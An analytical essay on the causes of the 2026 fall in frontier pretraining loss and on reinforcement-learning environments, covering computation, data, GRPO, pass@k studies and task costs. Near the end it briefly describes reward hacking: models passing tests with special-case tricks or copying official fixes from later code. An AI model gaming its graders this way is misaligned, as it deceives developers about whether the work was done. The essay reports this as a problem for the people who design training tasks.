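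In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted one straight line to the years before February 2026 and another to the months after. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year along the first line and 0.156 a year along the second, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased model, which has the lowest loss.

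Progress slowed even more sharply than the first line shows. The loss fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.009 over the next 14 months, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was still only slightly better by this measure. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger, and GPT-5.5 later reached about the same loss. Most of the fall therefore came after GPT-5.5.

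The losses behind GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost identical, as one would expect if OpenAI had reused one base model or trained very similar ones. The flat stretch therefore does not have to mean that OpenAI kept trying to improve its base models and failed. The models still improved a great deal through later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, despite having about the same loss.

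Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links the recent fall in loss to particular abilities. 自由時報 reports that OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss dropped below 0.8, and breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI's internal models kept improving at the rate METR fitted, they would enter that range around February 2027. Pachocki's forecast suggests that he doesn't expect text to run out soon, though he could be wrong.

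### Whether the break is real

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has acknowledged using only a small amount of test text. All the models were tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss and has little effect on comparisons. A bigger danger is that a small sample happens to suit the newer models. For example, if much of the code uses a programming library that became popular in 2025, a model trained in 2026 will predict that code better even if it is no better at predicting code in general.

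Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose two models each have negative logarithms that add up to 90 for a piece of code. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the code into 100 tokens and the second's cuts it into 115, the first model's loss is 0.90 and the second's is 0.78, even though the second has not predicted the code any better.

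OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which raises the loss per token. If it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would be 0.961 in the new units. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement, and the tokenizer change might explain part of the apparent stall.

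That change can't explain the fall in 2026, which came much later. Another new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 15% more tokens to account for the whole difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could rule this out by publishing the loss per character.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who writes about AI risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Ord has also objected that the test uses only code. Developers have emphasised code more in recent training, so newer models could have improved more on code than on other text. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mixture as something laboratories could still improve.

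In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested Ord's objection on 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data and correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that testing on code makes little difference.

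This is reassuring about loss on code in general, but it does not fully answer Ord. The models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a much larger model usually predicts every kind of text better. That alone is enough to produce a strong correlation. One company could still have shifted its training towards code in early 2026 and gained more on code than on prose. A second series from OpenAI, measured on ordinary prose, would settle this question.

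Anthropic's loss curve gives some support for a real improvement. The company published it on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to Pachocki. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports that the November model's loss was much lower than that of the earlier models (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

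The two curves cannot show which company is better at pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. But a quirk in OpenAI's test set could not have made Anthropic's curve fall.

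### Explaining the 2026 improvement

New text did not start appearing on the web seven times faster in February 2026. OpenAI's crawler had become more active, so the company could have trained on more existing text, but the benefit would probably have been small. Chinchilla's formula predicts that even going from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.026, whereas the loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The formula describes general text, so its estimate for code is imprecise, but the gap between the two figures is large.

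#### Computation

The fall in loss probably came more from added computation than from new web text. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy said that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times as much pretraining computation. If so, the loss fell by 0.037 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 with roughly ten times the computation.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 21 months after GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's training computation grew fivefold a year, as it has across leading models, it would have grown about 17-fold between the two releases. If each tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same 0.037, this growth would have lowered it by 0.045, or about 40% of the actual fall. The rest would require an 80-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about 12-fold a year. This is close to Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for the whole field, although Ho's figure includes gains from later stages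 of training.

The calculation depends heavily on GPT-4.5. If its training went badly, 0.037 is too low for a tenfold increase in computation. At 0.06, computation would explain almost two thirds of the fall. But some of GPT-4.5's improvement must have come from better methods, which would make 0.037 too high.

Raschka asked for the same chart plotted against training computation, which would separate the two causes much better than plotting against time. According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributed OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Pachocki has first-hand access to all the data, but his explanation does not separate the two causes and gives no figures.

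Anthropic's record suggests that a company can improve its models without enormous training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4, the largest known training run. 机器之心 reports that many of the Claude models took far fewer operations than the threshold.

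McCandlish's figure also gives a rough estimate of how much text Anthropic needed. By Chinchilla's rule, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. At the higher ratios of tokens to parameters that Microsoft AI found best for its sparse models, it would use 41 trillion to 58 trillion. The web has an estimated 60 trillion to 150 trillion tokens of good text, so Anthropic could have trained these models without using all of it, unless it overtrained them heavily.

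#### Methods and automation

The effects of better training methods are hard to separate from those of more computation because, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some methods help more in larger runs. A laboratory that increased its computation would then become more efficient even if its researchers discovered nothing new that year.

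AI systems may also have helped researchers find improvements. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Pachocki said that automation had played only a small part in the year's progress, according to 自由時報.

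Automation may have mattered more at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also covers models after all their training, so it is weak evidence about pretraining alone.

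Automation is compatible with the other explanations, because an agent that speeds up research still has to find a specific improvement, such as a better filter for web pages or a more stable way to train a large model.

#### Text from outside the web

OpenAI could also have improved its data without crawling more pages. It could have chosen better pages, paid people to write new material or had models generate it. Its coding agents produce large amounts of code and records of how they solved problems. Any of this could make a model better at predicting OpenAI's own code, even if it helped less with other text.

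OpenAI appears to have started looking for such text well before 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the company was hiring people to write new software and solve mathematics problems, and to explain how they did it. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of this material it used in its 2026 models. Patel and Han's small experiments, in which better data gave a larger gain than better models, make the explanation plausible, but they can't show what OpenAI did.

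If text like this produced much of the improvement, data would still be central to progress, but the number of pages a crawler can reach would matter less. A laboratory would benefit more from good experts, good agents and many users working on difficult problems.

#### Failed runs

The simplest explanation for part of the change is that OpenAI's earlier training runs went badly and its later ones didn't. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had completed at least two large runs for a model code-named Orion, and that both had fallen short of its researchers' hopes. During one run, the researchers realised that their data was less diverse than they had thought, which smaller trials had not revealed.

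In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which reporters identified as Orion. It had a lower loss than any earlier model in the series, so the run improved on GPT-4. But it cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o.

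That month The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs in its pretraining process. In December it reported that OpenAI had used lessons from that work in another model, Garlic, which was doing well in internal tests. These reports are second-hand and based largely on unnamed sources and internal messages.

OpenAI's own figures fit the reports well. The loss was almost flat through GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and began to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. If the reports are right, some of the fall in 2026 came from fixing a bug, which gave OpenAI an improvement it should already have had. In that case, the rate METR fitted may be too fast to last.

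The Orion reports also partly support the idea that data can limit progress, since poor data diversity was one of the problems. But OpenAI's results improved within months with the same public web available to it, so the cause of the problems must have been something the company could change.

### Google's account of Gemini

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly still fixing its pretraining. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, wrote on X that Gemini 3's success came from better pretraining and post-training. He said the improvement in pretraining since Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals had first-hand knowledge, but he was promoting a new product and gave no losses, token counts or computing budget to support the claim.

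Sebastian Borgeaud helped lead Gemini 3's pretraining and was a main author on the Chinchilla paper. In a December 2025 interview with the investor Matt Turck, he credited many separate improvements by a large team and did not name a decisive one. He also said that researchers were moving from effectively unlimited data to limited data, and that this changes the questions they work on.

Borgeaud's remarks about limited data fit poorly with Matthew Prince's explanation that Google pulled ahead because its crawlers reach more pages. If Google's index had given Gemini a large new supply of useful text, its pretraining team would have had less reason to worry about running short. But the remarks don't rule out a smaller advantage, because a company can be short of text and still have more than its competitors.

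A strong base model also did not put Google far ahead. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2, released about three weeks later, scored 152.0. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives overlapping error ranges for the two scores. OpenAI almost matched Google even though OpenAI's own measure of pretraining had barely changed since GPT-4. If Google had much better pretraining at that point, later training made up most of the difference.

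According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, which the company attributed in October 2026 to more computing power and greater organisational investment. The company said that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The index measures finished models, so the explanation covers later training as well as pretraining.

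A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, emphasized a different cause. In an interview reported by The News International, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or different definitions of progress. The difference between them is a reason to be careful with any single explanation from a company, even a first-hand one.

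None of these accounts credits a larger crawl. But Google's silence is only weak evidence that its index made no difference, because Google has reasons not to mention one. It is in court over its search monopoly, and regulators are pressing it to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI.

### Plenty of data and a weak result

Meta had a great deal of data for Llama 4 and still got a disappointing result. It released two of the models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. According to Meta's documentation, it trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, counting images as well as text. Scout's total is larger than the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3.

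Meta also had text that other companies could not easily get. It said its training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram and conversations with its Meta AI assistant. If access to more text were enough to produce a leading model, Meta should have been well placed to build one.

Developers were unimpressed by Meta's Maverick. DeepSeek's updated V3, built on a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored higher on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Maverick at first ranked near the top of LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked far lower. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, after engineers struggled to improve it enough to justify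 a release.

Llama 4 shows that a company can have more tokens than a competitor, an exclusive source of human writing and plenty of computing power, and still end up with a worse model. It does not show that the extra data was useless, because Meta published no version trained on less text, and weak later training could have spoiled a good base model. Social-media posts may also be a poor source of what benchmarks test, such as mathematics and programming.

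## Reinforcement-learning environments as a source of progress

OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, while the loss of its base models barely fell. Most of that improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks that software can grade. Experiments suggest that this training mainly makes a model reliable at things its base model could do only occasionally, and sometimes lets it combine skills in new ways. A better base model therefore tends to gain more from it. The tasks are expensive to build and check, and developers could run short of good ones.

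### One training step

Suppose a program counts the days between two dates. Its code ignores leap years, so it gives 59 for 1 January to 1 March 2024 instead of 60. A developer can turn this bug into a training task. The prompt describes the bug and asks for a fix, and the model can read, edit and run the program's files. The model makes, say, 64 attempts, each starting from an identical copy of the program. The attempts can differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. An automatic grader then tests each result and scores it 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

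GRPO, a widely used training method, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If four of the 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.0625, so each pass counts as +0.94 and each failure as −0.06. Many versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. Over many steps, the model fixes this kind of bug more often.

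If all 64 attempts at a task pass or all 64 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. Several wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. A task is therefore useful only for part of a model's training, and a stronger model needs harder tasks.

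### What an environment needs

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, lists four things that a reinforcement-learning task needs:

- **A world** to act in. For the date bug, this is the program, the other software it depends on and a computer to run them.
- **An intent**, which is the goal the model should achieve, such as the fix described in the bug report.
- **Tools** for acting on the world, such as a text editor and a command line.
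- **A grader** that measures how well the result meets the goal.

The training system must also be able to reset the world exactly, so that every attempt starts from the same point.

People had already written billions of web pages for their own reasons, so developers only had to collect and clean them. Hall argues that no comparable stock of tasks exists, because the exact conditions of a job disappear once someone has done it. Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions of their code, describe bugs in writing and create automated tests.

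Even in software, most recorded work can't be turned into usable tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and changed a test, and 2,294 of those became working tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too. At those rates, roughly 0.6% of the original changes would yield a sound task.

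Strict web filters also discard nearly everything, but web text is plentiful and takes little work to filter. If a code change has no test, a developer who wants to train a model on it has to write one.

### Better results from the same base model

The clearest sign that later training drove recent gains is that o3 scored 149 on a capability index, 22 points above GPT-4o, even though their base models have almost the same loss. Anthropic used this index in its reply to Pachocki, and oaoage lists more scores on it. OpenAI's o1, with almost the same loss, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. OpenAI released it without the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

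SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o's, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to later training alone. This slightly overstates the role of training, because o1 and o3 also use more computation on each question by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer. But they learned to use those chains productively through reinforcement learning, so the effects of training and extra computation are hard to separate.

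SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from pretraining while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, so the flat loss doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI's experience shows how much a company can improve its models without a better base model, but not that it should try to do so.

DeepSeek provided the best-known comparison of one base model before and after reinforcement learning. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Some of that gain may have come from learning to format answers, which base models often do badly.

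Later work measured how the gains grow with computation. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with computation C, r₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much computation, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much.

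Pretraining also has diminishing returns, but a reinforcement-learning run like this one reaches nearly all of its possible gain much sooner. To go further, a developer has to raise the ceiling on performance. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the most effective way to do this was to use a larger model. A large sparse model matched the performance of an 8-billion-parameter dense model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, then surpassed it.

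### New abilities or existing ones

Pachocki argues that methods for improving AI models mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The best-known experimental support for that view is a 2025 study from Tsinghua University, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

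An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| Model | Pass rate on problem A | Pass rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model nine times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

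Yue and colleagues found this pattern with models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the team checked 25 hard problems that a base model had answered correctly, it found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions.

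#### The replies

Others have found cases where reinforcement learning does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. The model could already solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, so reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on them. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, by up to 42 points on problems longer than any in pretraining. The training problems had to be slightly too hard for the model but not out of reach.

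In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the imitation step, in which developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. With a 1-billion-parameter model, they found that reinforcement learning after this step improved pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while skipping the step let both improve. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, where some of the base models in Yue's study had not yet caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions.

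In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and found that the effect varied by task. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

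The team also looked at the strategies behind the answers. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

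#### Combining skills

Much of the disagreement makes sense if models can learn new combinations of skills more easily than new skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which they had not seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result with puzzles that require combining several numbers to reach a target. Models trained on smaller puzzles learned to reuse parts of their solutions in larger ones.

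Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to combine skills it already has. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could reliably perform every part of a task but never produced a complete solution during training, so no attempt earned a reward and they didn't improve. After a modest number of worked examples showing the parts combined, these models sometimes produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

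New kinds of solution are much harder for models to learn. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy from the one it had practised. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that a small model could combine programming skills it had practised separately, but failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

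These experiments used far smaller models and shorter training than the leading laboratories use. OpenAI has since reported breakthroughs on open mathematical problems, so its finished models can produce solutions nobody had written down. But those models also started from much better base models, so the breakthroughs don't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

In practice, making a rare success reliable can matter as much as adding a new ability. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the job about 1% of the time. At 99% a step, it completes the job about 82% of the time. A user who needs that job done would call the improvement a new ability, even if the base model could already perform every step.

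### How much one score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, when the two results are equally likely. If the model passes only 3% of the time, the score is nearly always a fail and carries about 0.19 bits on average, so 64 attempts yield about 12 bits.

A web page contains far more information than the 12 bits that 64 attempts at a task produce. The better of the two Qwen3 models in Greene's compression test needed 0.60 bits for each byte of a news article. At that rate, an 800-word post with 5,000 bytes of text carries about 3,000 bits that the model could not predict. The post is about 1,000 tokens long. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that a single attempt at a task will soon average around 500,000 tokens, so 64 attempts would take 32 million.

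This comparison exaggerates the difference in usefulness. Many of the page's bits only record which synonym the writer chose, while each score measures whether the model achieved exactly what the developer wanted. Twelve bits are also enough to pick one option out of 4,096, so a few scores can help a lot if a good strategy is already among the model's options.

Reinforcement-learning environments can't replace text as a source of facts. Practice at fixing date bugs will never teach a model who won a council by-election, and a model that had to guess names until a grader accepted one would learn the result very inefficiently. Reinforcement learning is therefore a partial substitute for more web text, because it can improve how a model uses what it knows, but the model must still get most of its knowledge elsewhere.

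### Gains beyond the practised tasks

Reinforcement learning would have a narrower effect on overall progress if it helped only with tasks that software can grade. To test how far the gains spread, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other skills.

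Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed their model's scores on six general benchmarks, while training it to imitate worked solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities than some alternatives do.

Most of these tests have answer keys, so they provide little evidence about whether a model gives better advice or writes a better essay. Developers can extend reinforcement learning to such work by having another model grade the output against a list of criteria, which Barber and Denain describe as a standard kind of grader. However, the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the work well. Even automatic tests miss some aspects of quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the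 same tests even though some are much better designed than others.

Developers have responded partly by building tasks for more kinds of work. Barber and Denain report rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expenses, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. If training on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others, a company can still make a broadly useful model by training it on enough kinds of tasks, but it has to pay for all of them.

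### Why a better base model makes practice more effective

A model learns from a task only if at least one attempt succeeds. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of including a success. If better pretraining raises the rate to once in 100, the chance rises to 47%. The model then learns much more from the same tasks, so improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning may multiply each other.

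Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could afford to train many models and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Results from 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning fit this law:

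R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. The first part, f(L), rises as the pretraining loss L falls. The second part is the gain from additional reinforcement-learning computation C, compared with a reference amount C_ref. The rate of gain, g, grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with model size N.

For example, suppose one base model solves 30% of puzzles at the reference amount of computation and gains 5 percentage points from every tenfold increase. A better model starts at 40% and gains 8 points. After a hundredfold increase, they solve 40% and 56%, so the better model's lead has grown from 10 points to 16.

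The rank correlations with pretraining loss were very strong, between −0.93 and −0.99. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because gains shrink as a model approaches a perfect score. Both experiments also used models much smaller than the leading ones.

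The law also suggests how to divide a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a chess model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, but pretraining still got most of the computation. Pretraining was also often the better use of computation when the goal was to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, which fits with the finding that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability.

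#### The right pretraining text

The kind of text a model is trained on matters as well as the amount. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on hard mathematics. Making the model four times as large raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning but hardly changed how much it improved. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original 50 billion made the improvement much larger.

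Developers often add such text in mid-training, a stage after general pretraining that uses smaller amounts of selected text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning recipe worked well on Qwen and failed completely on Llama. It attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training on text full of reasoning, from which the model had already learned to sometimes check and correct its work.

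Reinforcement learning can work with only a little relevant pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could apply its arithmetic to stories in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning failed when such stories made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, but worked well at 1%, even though the stories were very simple.

If these results hold for large models, a company that gets better pretraining from a wider crawl could keep or even increase its advantage through reinforcement learning. But the advantage from additional general web text is small to begin with, and the text that helped most in these experiments was mathematics, which developers can get without a search engine. A rival could also catch up by training on better tasks.

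Reinforcement learning can also benefit base models. Barber and Denain report that developers save successful attempts from reinforcement learning and use them as text in mid-training. A laboratory with many good tasks can therefore produce useful synthetic data for its next base model.

### The cost and supply of tasks

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though in rare cases a complex programming task can cost $20,000. The surrounding environment may cost more. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000, but a single copy can support hundreds of tasks. By comparison, Minhas and Nigam's software could clean about 127 million web pages for the price of one $1,000 task.

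Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million individual tasks if all of it were spent on them. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one supplier, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. The two-year-old company builds copies of popular apps for AI training.

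These sums are still small next to the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Mechanize estimates the computation for a single task as follows:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the computation costs $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay for good tasks because cheap ones waste expensive computation. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The price of $15 per million tokens is also closer to what customers pay than to what a laboratory spends on its own computers. At a fifth of that price, the computation would cost $480, which is within the usual price range for the task.

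#### Whether good tasks will run short

The most common concern among the people Barber and Denain interviewed was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. If the tests for the date bug use only dates in 2024, a model can pass by adding one day to any period that includes February 2024. In some coding tasks, models have found the official fix by looking at later versions of the program. Training rewards these tricks just as it rewards honest solutions, so developers have to test and revise each grader many times.

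Quality control is also hard to scale up. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Another company couldn't make tasks of the required quality fast enough to meet demand. A model may also learn nothing from a sound task. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) argues that models fail to learn some problems even when a few of their attempts earn a reward.

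Developers can create more training tasks by building harder ones from those they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the model needs the answer to one before it can solve the other. The final answer can still be checked automatically. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. Results on ordinary tests also improved.

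Joined problems draw on the same skills as the original problems, so they can't replace tasks from a field that has none. The shortage is likely to be worst in work where success takes months to judge or experts disagree about it, because a company can't just pay someone to write a reliable test. In programming and routine office work, developers can order more tasks, so they would probably face higher costs and slower progress before they faced a hard limit. The data wall is different because the stock of human-written web text grows slowly whatever anyone pays.
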